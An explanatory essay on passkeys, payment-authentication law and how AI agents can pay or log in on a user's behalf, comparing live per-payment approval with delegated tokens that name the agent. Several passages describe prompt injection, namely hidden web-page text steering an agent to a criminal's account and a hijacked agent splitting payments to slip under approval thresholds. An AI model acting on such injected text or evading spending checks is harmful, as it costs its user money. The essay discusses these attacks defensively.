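# Strong authentication, human presence and AI agents

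## What strong authentication proves about a person

Authentication is how a computer system establishes that whoever is asking for access holds a particular account. Strong authentication requires at least two independent kinds of evidence, called factors. Examples include a banking app that requires a fingerprint before a transfer and a website that accepts a passkey, a cryptographic key that a phone or laptop holds in place of a password. Services use strong authentication to establish identity, and banks also treat a customer's approval of a payment as evidence that the customer decided to pay.

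Two developments weaken that conclusion. AI agents, meaning software built on an AI model that takes actions on a user's behalf, can log in and pay while the user is away. Telephone fraudsters, some using AI systems to hold the conversation, coach people through approvals that are technically valid. Regulators, standards bodies and payment firms disagree about the remedy. Some want a live person at every payment, some want agents to carry verifiable authority of their own, and some want the rules to fix in advance who bears the loss. Their dispute is about how much an approval proves, which is less than most people would guess.

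### Factors and assurance levels

Authentication factors come in three classes: something a person knows, such as a password or PIN; something a person has, such as a phone or hardware key; and something a person is, such as a fingerprint. Combining classes helps because they fail in different ways. A thief who guesses a password, for example, still lacks the phone. A passkey on a phone supplies two factors, because the phone is something the user has and the PIN or fingerprint that unlocks the key is something the user knows or is.

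*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton et al., 2025), the rules that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes for federal agencies, defines three levels of authentication. The lowest accepts a single factor, the middle requires two distinct factors, and the highest requires two factors plus a cryptographic key that cannot be exported from the device. At every level, a fingerprint counts only when used with a physical device.

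Each higher level gives more confidence that the person logging in controls an authenticator (the device or secret) tied to the account. Even the "very high confidence" of the top level applies only to control and does not establish who is holding the device or what that person intends.

### How a passkey login works

The specification behind passkeys is W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), from the World Wide Web Consortium, the body that maintains the web's technical standards. When a user creates a passkey, the device generates a pair of keys. The website receives the public key and stores it. The private key stays with the user's authenticator, though many authenticators now sync encrypted copies between the user's devices. A later login runs like this:

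1. The website's server sends a challenge, a string of fresh random bytes.
2. The browser bundles the challenge with the web address of the page making the request, hashes the bundle (boils it down to a short fingerprint), and passes the hash to the authenticator along with the site's domain.
3. The authenticator looks for keys registered to that domain and discards all others.
4. A prompt appears, and the user responds with a touch, a PIN or a biometric.
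5. The authenticator writes a short record of its own, normally 37 bytes: a 32-byte hash of the domain, one byte of flags and a four-byte usage counter. It then signs that record joined to the browser's hash, using the private key.
6. The server checks the signature against the stored public key, confirms that the challenge is the one it sent and that the address and domain are its own, and reads the flags.

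The signature is Sign(private key, authenticator data ‖ SHA-256(client data)), where the client data is the browser's bundle and ‖ means "followed by".

Each login uses a new challenge, so an attacker cannot replay a signature recorded earlier. Tying each key to a domain prevents phishing. A copy of a bank's website at a look-alike address gets no usable signature, even if the page has completely fooled the user, because the authenticator has no key for that address. Temoshok and colleagues define phishing resistance as protection that does not rely on "the vigilance of the claimant". One-time codes are not phishing-resistant, because a victim can read six digits aloud to a caller, who types them into the real site. Nobody can read out a passkey signature, so a caller who wants money from a passkey user has to get the user to act on the real site, with the real device.

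### Two bits for a human being

The authenticator sends the server two bits about the user's involvement in the flags byte. The user presence flag means someone interacted with the authenticator, typically by touching it. The user verification flag means the authenticator also checked who it was, by PIN or biometric.

W3C requires the authenticator to test for user presence at every login and the server to check the presence flag, so a passkey login with nobody there does not conform to the standard. However, the latest version, which became a W3C Recommendation in August 2026, lets a site create a passkey in the background once the user has consented. This is meant to move password accounts over to passkeys without a dialogue box, according to PPC Land's *webauthn level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains* (2026). Websites can mark user verification as required, preferred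 or discouraged, and unless it is required, the server should ignore the verification flag.

User verification happens on the device, and the site learns only whether it succeeded. Two verified logins with the same passkey indicate the same user, but W3C notes that this "same user" may be several people, because a household can enrol several fingerprints on one tablet or share a PIN.

The flags are only as reliable as the authenticator that sets them. An authenticator may be a sealed hardware key or software running inside the browser, and W3C acknowledges that data from the software kind may be no more trustworthy than the browser's. A site can ask for attestation, a signed statement of what kind of authenticator made the key. But Temoshok and colleagues advise public-facing services not to require it, because few consumer products offer it and refusing the rest would push people back to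 weaker methods. Ordinary consumer sites therefore mostly take the two flags on trust. Software that generates its own passkey signatures could break the standard by setting both flags with no person present, and its signatures would still verify.

Passkeys can also be shared. Some providers have built sharing in as a feature, so PPC Land is wrong to say that passkeys in general cannot be shared. It reports that Google Ads began requiring passkeys for sensitive account actions in July 2026, and gives this supposed limit as the reason advertising agencies on shared logins had to give each employee an account. Temoshok and colleagues tell government agencies to assume that any synced passkey used by a member of the public may have more than one holder. Their guidelines defend against credential theft but do not try to stop users from willingly handing over a credential because, they say, very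 few technical controls could. This matters for AI agents because handing over a credential is the simplest way to let an agent act.

### What "intent" means

NIST's concept of authentication intent seems to connect a user's presence to a decision. It means the process requires the user to respond explicitly to each authentication request. Typing a one-time code or pressing a button on a hardware key counts. A face scan alone does not necessarily count, because a phone's front camera can capture its owner's face while they are doing something else, so NIST also asks for a deliberate tap. NIST recommends intent at the middle assurance level and requires it at the highest. The user presence flag is one way to support it.

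The intent requirement makes it harder for malware on an infected computer to use a plugged-in key without the owner's knowledge. It covers only the user's intent to authenticate, not what happens during the session that follows. At the middle level, the guidelines recommend a fresh login at least every 24 hours and after an hour of inactivity. Between logins, the service accepts a session secret, such as a browser cookie, as proof of the user's identity, so any software that can use the session can act as that person.

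W3C's definition of user consent "encompasses reading and understanding prompts", and its specification describes a login signature as the authenticator's assertion that the user has consented to a specific transaction, such as completing a purchase. But the authenticator collects a gesture. No step in the specification measures whether the user read or understood the prompt, and it is hard to see how one could.

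### Approval in payment law

The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2; consolidated text in EUR-Lex, 2025) requires banks and other payment providers to use strong customer authentication (SCA) when a customer accesses a payment account online, starts an electronic payment, or takes any other remote action that carries a risk of fraud. SCA requires at least two elements from the three classes of factor, independent enough that a breach of one leaves the others reliable. Some low-risk cases are exempt. The UK included the same requirement in its Payment Services Regulations 2017 and kept it after leaving the EU.

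Remote payments carry a further requirement, dynamic linking, which ties an approval to one amount and one payee. Article 5 of the technical standards under the directive requires the provider to make the payer aware of both. The authentication code must be specific to that amount and payee, the provider may accept it only if it still matches them, and any change to either invalidates it. The provider must also protect the integrity of the information displayed to the payer throughout the process. These rules are meant to stop interception, such as when a customer approves £200 to the gas company and malware changes the order to £2,000 for someone else. Under dynamic linking, the altered order fails because the code no longer matches it.

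By itself, a passkey signature covers a domain and a challenge but not a payment's amount or payee. A bank that uses passkeys for payments has to include both in the signed data, for instance by deriving the challenge from them.

Machines can verify every part of Article 5 that concerns the code, but not whether the payer is "aware" of the payment details. In practice, a provider meets the awareness requirement by showing the details on a screen. Even this is weaker for a batch of payments, where one code may cover the total amount and a list of specified payees. In the European Banking Authority's *Dynamic linking for batch transactions*, a submitter asked whether the payer needs to be aware of every payee on the list.

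Payment law distinguishes authorised from unauthorised payments. Under PSD2, a payment is authorised only if the payer has consented to it in the form agreed with the provider. If a thief pays with a stolen card and PIN, the payment is unauthorised even though authentication succeeded, and the provider must normally refund it. If a customer denies authorising a payment, the provider's record that someone used the payment instrument is not necessarily enough to prove otherwise.

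A payment can be authorised even if the customer was deceived into making it, as a British case shows. In 2018 criminals deceived Fiona Philipp and her husband into having Barclays send £700,000, in two payments, to accounts in the United Arab Emirates, according to the press summary of the UK Supreme Court's *Philipp (Respondent) v Barclays Bank UK PLC (Appellant)* (2023). Mrs Philipp claimed that the bank had a duty not to carry out her instructions if it had reasonable grounds for believing that someone was defrauding her. The High Court gave summary judgment for the bank, and the Court of Appeal reversed it. The Supreme Court unanimously found for the bank, as UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2023) reports. Mrs Philipp had authorised the payments because she had given clear instructions herself. Lawyers and banks call this crime authorised push payment (APP) fraud. Later UK reimbursement rules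 changed who pays for the fraud, but the payments still count as authorised.

### The chain from approval to decision

A bank that reads an approval as a decision is relying on five claims, each of which can fail separately:

1. **Credential.** The right key, password or device produced the approval.
2. **Presence.** The right person was there.
3. **Sight.** That person saw the amount and the payee.
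4. **Understanding.** They knew what the payment was for and who would receive it.
5. **Will.** They freely wanted it made.

Cryptography verifies the credential very reliably. Flags from the authenticator provide only partial evidence of presence, because they depend on the device and cannot show which of two people sharing it was there. Technology can guarantee that the correct details reached the screen and that nobody altered them afterwards, but it is an assumption that anyone read them, understood them or intended the action.

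These assumptions were reasonable for a long time. People looking at a payment they had typed into their own device usually understood and wanted it, and exceptions were too rare to undermine the inference. The inference becomes unreliable when people start to pass the authentication checks without understanding or wanting the payment.

Suppose a woman's bank accepts passkeys, and £4,800 leaves her account for a payee she has never paid before. In one version, she has asked an AI agent to compare roofers' quotes, accept the best and pay the deposit, up to £5,000. She has given it her bank login and a passkey stored in software it can operate, so to the bank the payment appears to come from her. The agent pays at 3:10 a.m., while she is asleep.

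In the other version, a man phones her in the afternoon and says he is from her bank's fraud team. He tells her that someone is emptying her account and that she must move her money to a safe one. He stays on the line while she opens the real banking app. The screen shows £4,800 and the name he told her to expect. She checks the screen against what he said and puts her finger on the sensor.

| Link | Agent pays while she sleeps | She pays, on the phone to a fraudster | What the bank can check |
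|---|---|---|---|
| Credential | Holds | Holds | The signature |
| Presence | Fails, though both flags may be set | Holds | The flags, if the authenticator sets them correctly |
| Sight | Fails: only software read the details | Holds | That the right details appeared |
| Understanding | Partly holds: she knew the task and the limit, but not the payee | Fails: she thinks the account is a safe place for her money | Nothing |
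| Will | Probably holds: she wanted a roofer paid | Fails: she wants to keep the money she is sending away | Nothing |

The bank's records of the two payments can be identical, each showing a valid signature, both flags set, and a code that matches the amount and the payee. Yet she will be desperate to reverse the payment that satisfies every check, and in the morning she would probably stand by the one with two of the three checkable links broken.

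The legal categories do not distinguish the two payments any better. The telephone payment is authorised on the reasoning in Philipp. The agent's payment is harder to classify because it depends on whether a general instruction to software counts as consent in the form she agreed with her bank. She probably breached her agreement with the bank by lending out her login.

Stricter checks help with only one of these payments. If the bank accepted only hardware authenticators that require a live finger, the three o'clock payment would wait until she woke up, but the afternoon payment would go through as before. The agent could also be tricked. If one of the roofers' web pages contained hidden text that steered it to a criminal's account, an attack known as prompt injection, the payment would not be what she wanted, just as in the telephone case. She would lose the money, and the bank's record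 would look no different.

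## The case for a person approving every payment

The simplest remedy for the 3:10 a.m. payment to the roofer is to make the agent wait to pay until the woman wakes up, reads the payee and the amount, and approves. The agent can still compare the quotes, choose one and fill in the payment details beforehand.

Approval is valuable largely because it comes before the payment, when correcting an agent's mistake takes a few taps. Afterwards, the customer needs a refund from the merchant or a successful card dispute, and if the money went by bank transfer, the recipient may already have moved it on. Customers can also easily spot many of these mistakes, such as a duplicate order or a flight on the wrong date.

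A live check also helps against prompt injection. A criminal who hijacks the agent still cannot produce the woman's fingerprint, so he needs her to approve the payment without noticing the altered payee. This protection works only if the bank or wallet takes the payee and amount on the approval screen from the payment order itself, because a hijacked agent could write a false summary.

Live approval also lets the bank apply its ordinary rules on consent, refunds and disputes, because the customer has agreed to one payment to one payee. Those rules are harder to apply when the customer has approved only a budget. *What new rules for agentic AI in payments might look like*, an analysis of the UK position by the law firm Pinsent Masons, gives the example of a user who lets an agent spend £100 a month. That user has not specifically authorised any single transaction, so it is unclear which payments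 count as unauthorised and who bears the loss.

An approval that names the amount and payee also gives a bank or a court a definite record to examine. Without one, a dispute about the roofer would depend on what the woman meant by "the best quote". But the record can also hurt the customer, because under the reasoning in Philipp, she may find it harder to get her money back if she approved her agent's bad choice.

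### ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which follows this model, on November 13, 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) calls it the first wallet that lets agents pay without access to the user's card details and requires a security check for every purchase. American Express, Mastercard and Visa helped to build it. Reuters' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026) reports that it works through "dots", OpenAI's always-on agents, and is initially open to US ChatGPT Pro subscribers who are at least 18 and hold an eligible US card.

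The user adds a card to ChatGPT Wallet once. Before each purchase, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'*). OpenAI keeps the approval as a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy. Only then does the payment network issue a payment token, a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date. The agent completes the purchase with the token, and the charge goes to the real card, whose number neither the agent nor the merchant sees. Because the token is issued only after approval, a confused or hijacked agent has no Wallet card number to spend with until the user approves.

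The United States has no general equivalent of SCA, so OpenAI and its partners include this check by choice. A European version would probably need changes to satisfy dynamic linking, such as an approval screen that shows the payee as well as the total.

OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on launch day, put most of the responsibility on the user. Users are responsible for what their dots do and for transactions made on their behalf. They must give suitable purchase guidance, monitor their accounts and promptly report errors to their bank or payment provider. Separate Wallet terms also apply. Cardholders keep their existing protections for eligible disputes, such as a defective item, but those protections fit less well when the agent chose the wrong item and the item itself is fine. The user will also have seen and approved the order by then.

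An approved purchase can still fail at the merchant's end. A live approval satisfies the card network, but a merchant that sees only a bot at checkout learns little from it. Shops have spent years tuning their defences to stop automated checkout, and Pogorelec (2026), in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*, points out that they must now tell wanted bots from unwanted ones. The tokens work with existing checkouts, but the fraud systems in front of those checkouts may still refuse them. OpenAI asks merchants to recognise Web Bot Auth, a method for verifying signed requests from bots. Constantin reports that United Airlines will block agents from booking tickets and that Amazon stops them buying on its platform.

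The Wallet is OpenAI's second attempt. Its first, Instant Checkout, let users buy without leaving the chat and started in the US in September 2025 with Etsy and Shopify, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*. It also had a person approve every purchase. Fortune's *OpenAI rolls out ‘instant’ purchases directly from ChatGPT* (2025) describes users confirming the order and payment in the chat. In March 2026 OpenAI decided to let merchants use their own checkouts while it concentrated on helping people find products. OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the first version was not flexible enough.

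Instant Checkout's reported failure to drive sales counts for little against live approval. So few sellers took part that there was little to buy, and merchants had their own reasons for wanting to control the checkout. Shopify's president told an investor conference that only around a dozen of its merchants were selling through AI tools, Retail Systems reports. People involved with Instant Checkout said that it did not drive sales, according to Modern Retail's *Digital Marketing Redux* (2026), which also relays a report that users were researching products in ChatGPT without buying them there. The Wallet addresses merchants' wish for control by paying at their existing checkout and leaving them in charge of pricing, delivery and returns.

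### What European rules demand when an agent pays

Under PSD2, the payer, the payee, or a licensed provider acting at the payer's request can start a payment. Software has no legal standing, so a payment that a customer's agent starts most naturally counts as the customer's, and SCA applies to it. If the AI company itself places payment orders with the customer's bank, it may need a licence as a payment initiation provider.

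Authentication causes little difficulty when the customer is present, because the agent prepares the payment and the customer authenticates it. If the customer is absent, the agent cannot supply a fingerprint, as Pinsent Masons observes. It could supply a password and a stored key, but only if the customer shared them, and the bank would then be checking that the agent has the customer's secrets.

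PSD2's consent rules are a smaller obstacle to payments by AI agents than its authentication rules. A payer can consent to a series of payments, so a bank could write terms that treat a standing instruction to an agent as consent. But strong customer authentication (SCA) and dynamic linking apply separately to each remote payment the payer starts. Lawyers and payment firms have several ways around this requirement, though most work for only some purchases.

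One option is to authenticate the customer once, when she sets up the mandate (the signed record of what the agent may buy). A woman with a leaking roof, for example, would approve "a roofer, up to £5,000" with her fingerprint, and the bank would know that the instruction was hers. But at that moment there is no payee or exact amount, so no authentication code can be linked to them. The existing exemption for recurring payments does not help, because it covers only a series of payments of the same amount to the same payee, such as monthly instalments to a roofer she had already chosen.

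In a merchant-initiated payment, the mechanism behind many subscriptions, the customer authenticates when she agrees to a merchant's future charges, and the merchant later collects without her. The European Banking Authority's guidance puts such collections outside strong customer authentication (SCA) because the payee alone starts them, provided the customer authenticated any mandate she gave remotely. An agent that restocks the kitchen from one supermarket could fit this model, but one that shops around could not, because the customer would need an agreement with every merchant in advance. The same guidance, however, keeps SCA for payments that the payer starts through the payee, such as online card purchases. An agent that fills a basket and presses "buy" looks much more like a shopper making such a purchase than a merchant collecting a subscription fee.

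PSD2 reduces the risk of authorising an open-ended amount. If a customer authorises a payment initiated by or through a merchant without fixing the amount, and the charge exceeds what she could reasonably have expected, she has eight weeks to claim a refund. This right does not cover an unsuitable purchase at a price she could have expected.

A third route is the trusted payee list, which some banks let customers keep. The customer authenticates when she adds a payee, and the bank may then skip SCA for payments of any amount to that payee. The exemption doesn't cover a roofer she has never paid. Where it does apply, it removes the check on both the amount and the payee, so an agent that orders forty printers instead of four from a trusted shop would not be stopped at this stage.

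Low-value payments are also exempt, within narrow limits. Under the EU technical standards, a provider may skip SCA for a remote payment of up to €30. It must authenticate the customer again once the earlier payments since the last check total more than €100 or, if the provider counts payments instead, number more than five. An agent can therefore buy a few train tickets or phone top-ups, but the customer will have to authenticate again within days. The UK rules have the same structure, with limits in pounds.

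A further exemption lets providers with low fraud rates skip SCA on remote payments of up to €500 when real-time analysis finds little risk. That analysis must check for abnormal spending and for unusual information about the device or software in use, so an agent's purchase at 3 a.m. from a data centre could be flagged on both counts.

Each of these exemptions allows the payment provider to skip SCA, but the customer cannot insist on it. Providers have a reason to use the exemptions sparingly: if the customer's provider does not require SCA and the payment turns out to be unauthorised, the customer bears no loss unless she acted fraudulently.

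A time-limited token of narrow scope suits agents best. In Pinsent Masons' outline, the user links an account to the agent. This creates a token that the agent can use for later transactions until it expires. The bank can see and enforce the token's limits, and the user's own credentials stay with the user. In ChatGPT Wallet, by contrast, the network issues a token after the user has approved a particular purchase. Under current rules, a delegated token cannot replace SCA, because a provider may accept an authentication code only once and the token is meant to cover many purchases that nobody has chosen yet. Pinsent Masons therefore suggests that regulators may create a framework for agent credentials or write new SCA standards for delegated authority.

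### Where UK regulators stand

UK officials have accepted much of this diagnosis but have not yet changed the rules. Nikhil Rathi, chief executive of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), has said that accountability must stay clear when firms deploy agents and that the systems need the right human oversight, Pinsent Masons reports. His position is compatible with a person approving every payment but does not require it. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, went further and doubted that people could realistically oversee everything an agent does. She listed among the biggest issues how users securely give agents consent for multiple transactions and how disputes over erroneous or fraudulent transactions are resolved.

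The Mills Review, an inquiry by FCA executive director Sheldon Mills into AI's effect on retail financial services, expects agents to change how firms offer products, handle complaints and govern risk. It recommends that the FCA adopt an "agentic supervisory model". The law firm Pinsent Masons expects the findings to prompt an FCA review of which activities fall under regulation. The firm proposes splitting authorisation into two stages. A court or bank would first consider whether the user authorised the agent, and within what limits, and then whether each transaction stayed within those limits. The company that deployed the agent might take some responsibility for the second stage. Pinsent Masons also expects rules that let consumers pause, reverse or cap what an agent does, which would keep people in control without requiring them to approve each purchase.

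### A faster checkout button

The main objection to live approval is that it defeats the purpose of having an agent. Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School and founder of the company Integria AI, argues in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (2026) that an agent needing approval for every purchase is "a faster checkout button, not an agent". She thinks the Wallet's safeguard will not last and should not. She has a point, because a common use for a shopping agent is to watch a price and buy when it drops, and some prices last only minutes. A person who must be reachable for every purchase still has to do the waiting that the agent was meant to take over. OpenAI also seems to regard the present arrangement as temporary. Constantin reports that it expects users eventually to hand purchases over entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods.

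In Wagman's example, an agent books a family holiday on a $5,000 budget. It buys nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend, picks a hotel far from the beach, and agrees to revised terms from the airline's agent that leave out the checked bags. Every payment is authorised and every merchant delivers what the agent ordered. Wagman uses the example to argue for better mandates and liability rules, but it is also a fair test of live approval. A screen listing the flights would reveal the wrong weekend if it included the dates. It would reveal the missing bags only to a user who thought to look for them, and it would probably not mention the beach. Live approval therefore catches only errors that the screen makes visible, and only if the user reads it. Experiments on approvals give reason to doubt that users do.

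Defenders of live approval can keep the principle but apply it only to large or unusual payments, letting the agent make the rest alone. Wagman herself wants mandates to include conditions that send the agent back to the user, such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". European law already makes similar exemptions for small and low-risk payments. The £4,800 deposit would need the woman's approval, both because it is large and because the payee is new. A £12 box of nails from a shop she uses every month would go through without it. She would see few requests, and they would be more likely to deserve her attention.

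This is the most sensible version of the case for live approval, but it depends heavily on who applies the conditions. If the agent decides which payments are unusual, an agent hijacked by a prompt injection will not ask for approval. The bank or wallet has to decide, and it can reliably check only a few facts, such as the amount, the payee and the running total. Without a check on the running total, a hijacked agent could make thirty payments of £25 and never reach the threshold. A bank does not normally know whether a ticket is refundable or the dates are right, so conditions that depend on such details would still rely on the agent's judgement or the merchant's honesty.

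Payments below the threshold also have to go through without the user, so the bank needs another way to tell whether the software requesting them is her agent or a thief's.

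## The case for delegated logins that name the agent

A bank can tell a customer's agent from a thief's only if the agent has its own identity. Today the agent usually uses the customer's. Supporters of delegated authorization want to replace this with a verifiable grant that lets a named agent take specified actions for a named user, within limits. Supporters include identity specialists at NIST, the OpenID Foundation (which maintains a widely used login standard) and the FIDO Alliance (the industry body behind passkeys).

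### How agents log in today

The simplest way to let an agent into an account is to type the password into its chat window. A more careful user signs in herself, in a browser the agent controls, and then lets it take over the open session. A password manager can also fill in the credential without exposing it to the AI model. The password manager Dashlane says in a FIDO Alliance (2026) announcement that it uses confidential computing, which processes data in an isolated part of a chip, to let agents use passkeys without exposing them. All of these methods are credential sharing, because the agent acts through the user's own password, passkey or session.

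Passkeys prevent some of this. Delitz (2025), in *AI Agents Authentication*, points out that an agent on a remote server cannot trigger the fingerprint or PIN prompt, because the operating system on the user's device controls it. But a vault that holds the passkey and signs on the agent's behalf avoids that obstacle. Persona (2026), an identity-verification company, warns that an agent can satisfy all three classes of authentication factor once the user hands over the credentials.

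A hijacked agent cannot leak a password that a vault keeps hidden from it. But the login still identifies only the user to the service. The user presence flag is inaccurate if the vault's software sets it, and if the user signed in and then handed over the session, the flag was accurate only at login.

Services also often log an agent's actions exactly as if the user had taken them, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation (South, 2025). In the roofing example, the bank's log would show that the customer signed in and paid at 3:10 a.m. If she complained, neither she nor the bank could use the log to show whether her agent had made a mistake, a thief had got in, or she had changed her mind. She also could not give the agent only part of her access, because her login opens everything from her statements to her contact details. To shut the agent out,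 she would have to end the session or change the credential she uses herself.

NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, calls credential sharing a bad idea in all contexts. Its main concern is fields such as finance and health that need non-repudiation, meaning proof strong enough to stop people from later denying what they did. The post also acknowledges that people share credentials with agents because it is easy.

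### Three tokens

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper with the same lead author, sets out what a service should be able to verify: that it is dealing with an AI agent, which user the agent acts for, and whether that user has permitted the specific action.

Their design extends OAuth 2.0, the standard behind the screens that ask whether an app may see your calendar. In their example, a calendar service wants to read a traveller's itinerary from an airline. The traveller approves at the airline's own site, and the airline gives the calendar service a token, a piece of data that grants limited access. The calendar service never learns the traveller's password, and the token works even when the traveller is offline. OpenID Connect, the OpenID Foundation's standard, adds a signed ID token, issued by a provider such as Google,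 that identifies the user.

South and colleagues add two more tokens and use them in this order:

1. The user signs in to the provider and receives the usual ID token.
2. The user registers the agent with the provider, or the agent's vendor does so in the background. The agent gets an agent-ID token with a unique identifier and, optionally, details of its abilities and limits.
3. The user signs a delegation token. It contains references to the other two tokens, such as hashes of them, which tie it to one user and one agent. It also sets the scope (what the agent may do), an expiry time and a way to check for revocation.
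4. The agent presents its credentials to a service, which verifies the signatures, confirms that the tokens match and checks that the request falls within the scope.

The details about the agent's abilities matter, as another of the paper's examples shows. A physician's AI agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with ordinary credentials. The portal treats it as a physician and opens the full patient record, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent can process only text, so it makes a diagnosis without the video and adds a standard caveat that nobody notices. If the agent had logged in with an agent-ID token, the portal could have flagged the video for a person to review.

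AI companies can already put the user's name in the agent's web requests, but South and colleagues consider that too weak because services cannot verify the name. They suggest that the companies act as OpenID providers or partner with one.

### One token, from grant to revocation

South's OpenID Foundation paper describes a simpler pattern called "on behalf of". The access token identifies the user in a field called `sub` and the agent in a field called `act` or `azp`. The user approves on a consent screen, and the service's login server issues the token. This requires less of the user than the three-token design, in which she must sign the delegation herself.

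*OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Senarath and Dissanayaka, 2025) describes one version of such a login. It is an Internet-Draft, a working proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. The request for access includes a parameter identifying the agent, so the consent screen can show the user which agent she is approving. The agent must then authenticate itself before it receives the token.

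Suppose that the woman with the leaking roof banks somewhere that supports this. At 7 p.m. on Monday, 7 December 2026, she connects her agent. The bank's screen shows the agent's name and two permissions, to read her balance and to draft payments. She approves with her passkey, and the presence flag is true because she really is there. The agent receives a token like this:

| Field | Value | Purpose |
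|---|---|---|
| `sub` (subject) | `customer-20417` | Identifies the user |
| `act` (actor) | `roof-agent-7` | Identifies the agent |
| `aud` (audience) | The bank's accounts service | Makes the token useless elsewhere |
| `scope` | `balance:read payments:draft` | Lists the permitted actions |
| `exp` (expiry) | `1796720400` | Ends the token at 9 a.m. on Tuesday, in seconds counted from the start of 1970 |
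| `cnf` (confirmation) | A hash of the agent's public key | Makes a stolen copy useless without the agent's private key |

At 2:50 a.m. the agent requests her balance to check that she can afford the deposit. The accounts service verifies the token's bank signature, audience, expiry time and scope, along with the agent's proof that it holds the private key. It then returns the balance and logs that `roof-agent-7` read it for `customer-20417`.

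At 3:10 the agent tries to send £4,800 to the roofer. Its scope covers drafting payments but not sending them, so the service refuses and replies that the token lacks the necessary permission. A hijacked agent would get the same refusal, because the check is ordinary code running at the bank and nothing the agent has read on a web page can change it.

In Senarath and Dissanayaka's design, a refusal like this can start a new request for consent. But the woman is asleep, so the bank needs a way to reach her outside the agent's session. South recommends Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), a standard that sends the request to the user's own device so she can answer when convenient. The agent can check back periodically or wait for a notification while doing other work. At 7:30 her banking app shows the roofer's name and the amount, and she approves with her fingerprint. CIBA also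 allows a short message explaining the request, but the payee and amount should still come from the payment order.

The bank then issues a second token for this payment only. An ordinary scope such as "send payments" is too broad for that because it would cover any payee. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which NIST recommends for this problem, lets a request specify details such as the account and the amount. Because she has seen the payee and amount and authenticated for both, her approval could also satisfy dynamic linking.

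Once the roofer has the deposit, she removes the agent in her banking app, and her passkey and other connected apps keep working. Her bank can reject the agent's token immediately, because the same company runs the login server and the accounts service. Revocation is much harder across companies. A service that checks only the signature and expiry time will accept a revoked token until it expires, and the agent's token lasts 14 hours. A cautious bank would issue tokens that last minutes and make the agent renew them. South suggests also limiting the number of actions, since an agent can do a lot in a few minutes. He points to the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework, which lets companies tell each other about revocations in near real time.

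### Signed requests from browsing agents

Many agents skip these interfaces and use an ordinary browser to click through pages designed for people. OAuth's controls do not apply there, so the website needs another way to recognise a legitimate agent.

In Web Bot Auth, the method OpenAI asks merchants to recognise, the agent's operator publishes a public key and signs the agent's web requests with the matching private key. Each signature covers the site's domain and a short period of validity, so nobody can reuse it on another site or much later. The site, or the security company in front of it, fetches the public key and verifies the signature. This is better than checking the network address a request came from, because addresses change and many customers of a cloud provider may share them. South reports that Cloudflare and Vercel, which protect and host websites, are working on Web Bot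 Auth with Browserbase, which runs browsers for agents.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, introduced in October 2025, uses the same kind of signature for shopping. It lets a merchant verify that Visa trusts an agent and see whether the agent is browsing or paying.

A Web Bot Auth signature identifies the company operating the agent. It doesn't prove which user sent the agent or what she allowed, so a shop that lets the agent in based on its signature would still need a token before giving it access to her account.

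### What the standards bodies have published

The FIDO Alliance announced its Agentic Authentication Technical Working Group on April 28, 2026. Members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair it, and members from Amazon, Google and Okta are vice-chairs. Its task is to let users delegate to agents without giving up phishing resistance, and to draw a clear boundary between what the user does and what the agent does. (A separate FIDO group is working on payments, starting from Google's AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent.)

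The group has produced little that a bank could implement. FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* lists technical extensions, profiles, architectural frameworks and best practices, all in development. One aim is to let agents sign in without holding the user's raw credentials. In September the Alliance's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, listed three requirements in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026): verifiable identity for every agent, a defined scope for each transaction, and accountability with the power to revoke. He called the mechanisms for delivering them "the work ahead".

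NIST is still deciding what to build. In February, its *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) proposed a demonstration project and asked for comments. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the programme entry for a November talk on the planned project. In filings for a separate NIST inquiry into agent security, Okta, Twilio, Cloudflare and others asked for unique agent credentials, scoped authorization and revocation at machine speed, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). The filings agreed that NIST's existing identity guidelines, which define the assurance levels, are the right foundation but incomplete for agents.

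The IETF has moved a little further, though unevenly. Senarath and Dissanayaka's draft lapsed in February 2026, and WorkOS, a login vendor that favours the idea, noted that the OAuth working group had not adopted the draft. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), written by people from companies including OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and Okta, is more modest. It describes how to apply existing standards to agents and defines no new protocol. An IETF working group had adopted it by September.

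McGuinness (2026) notes in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that the `act` field exists, but no specification defines a consistent way to represent delegated agents across different kinds of token. Two companies could both support tokens that name the agent and still be unable to read each other's tokens.

### Objections and replies

Credential sharing works on almost any website without the site's cooperation, but a delegated login works only where the service has built one. Delegated logins also take more effort from the user. South and colleagues compare authorising an agent at each service to setting up a new email client, with one login after another. Supporters reply that much of the technology already exists, and vendors are adding the rest. FusionAuth, for example, can now exchange a user's token for a narrower one that an agent can use.

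The harder problem is that a site can easily refuse an agent that identifies itself. Amazon already stops agents from buying on its platform, so a developer whose agent passes for a human has a commercial reason not to make it identify itself. The law could require banks to accept agents, as PSD2 already requires them to let licensed companies access customers' payment accounts with the customer's consent. Online shops have no such duty, and I doubt that a technical standard alone will persuade them to accept agents.

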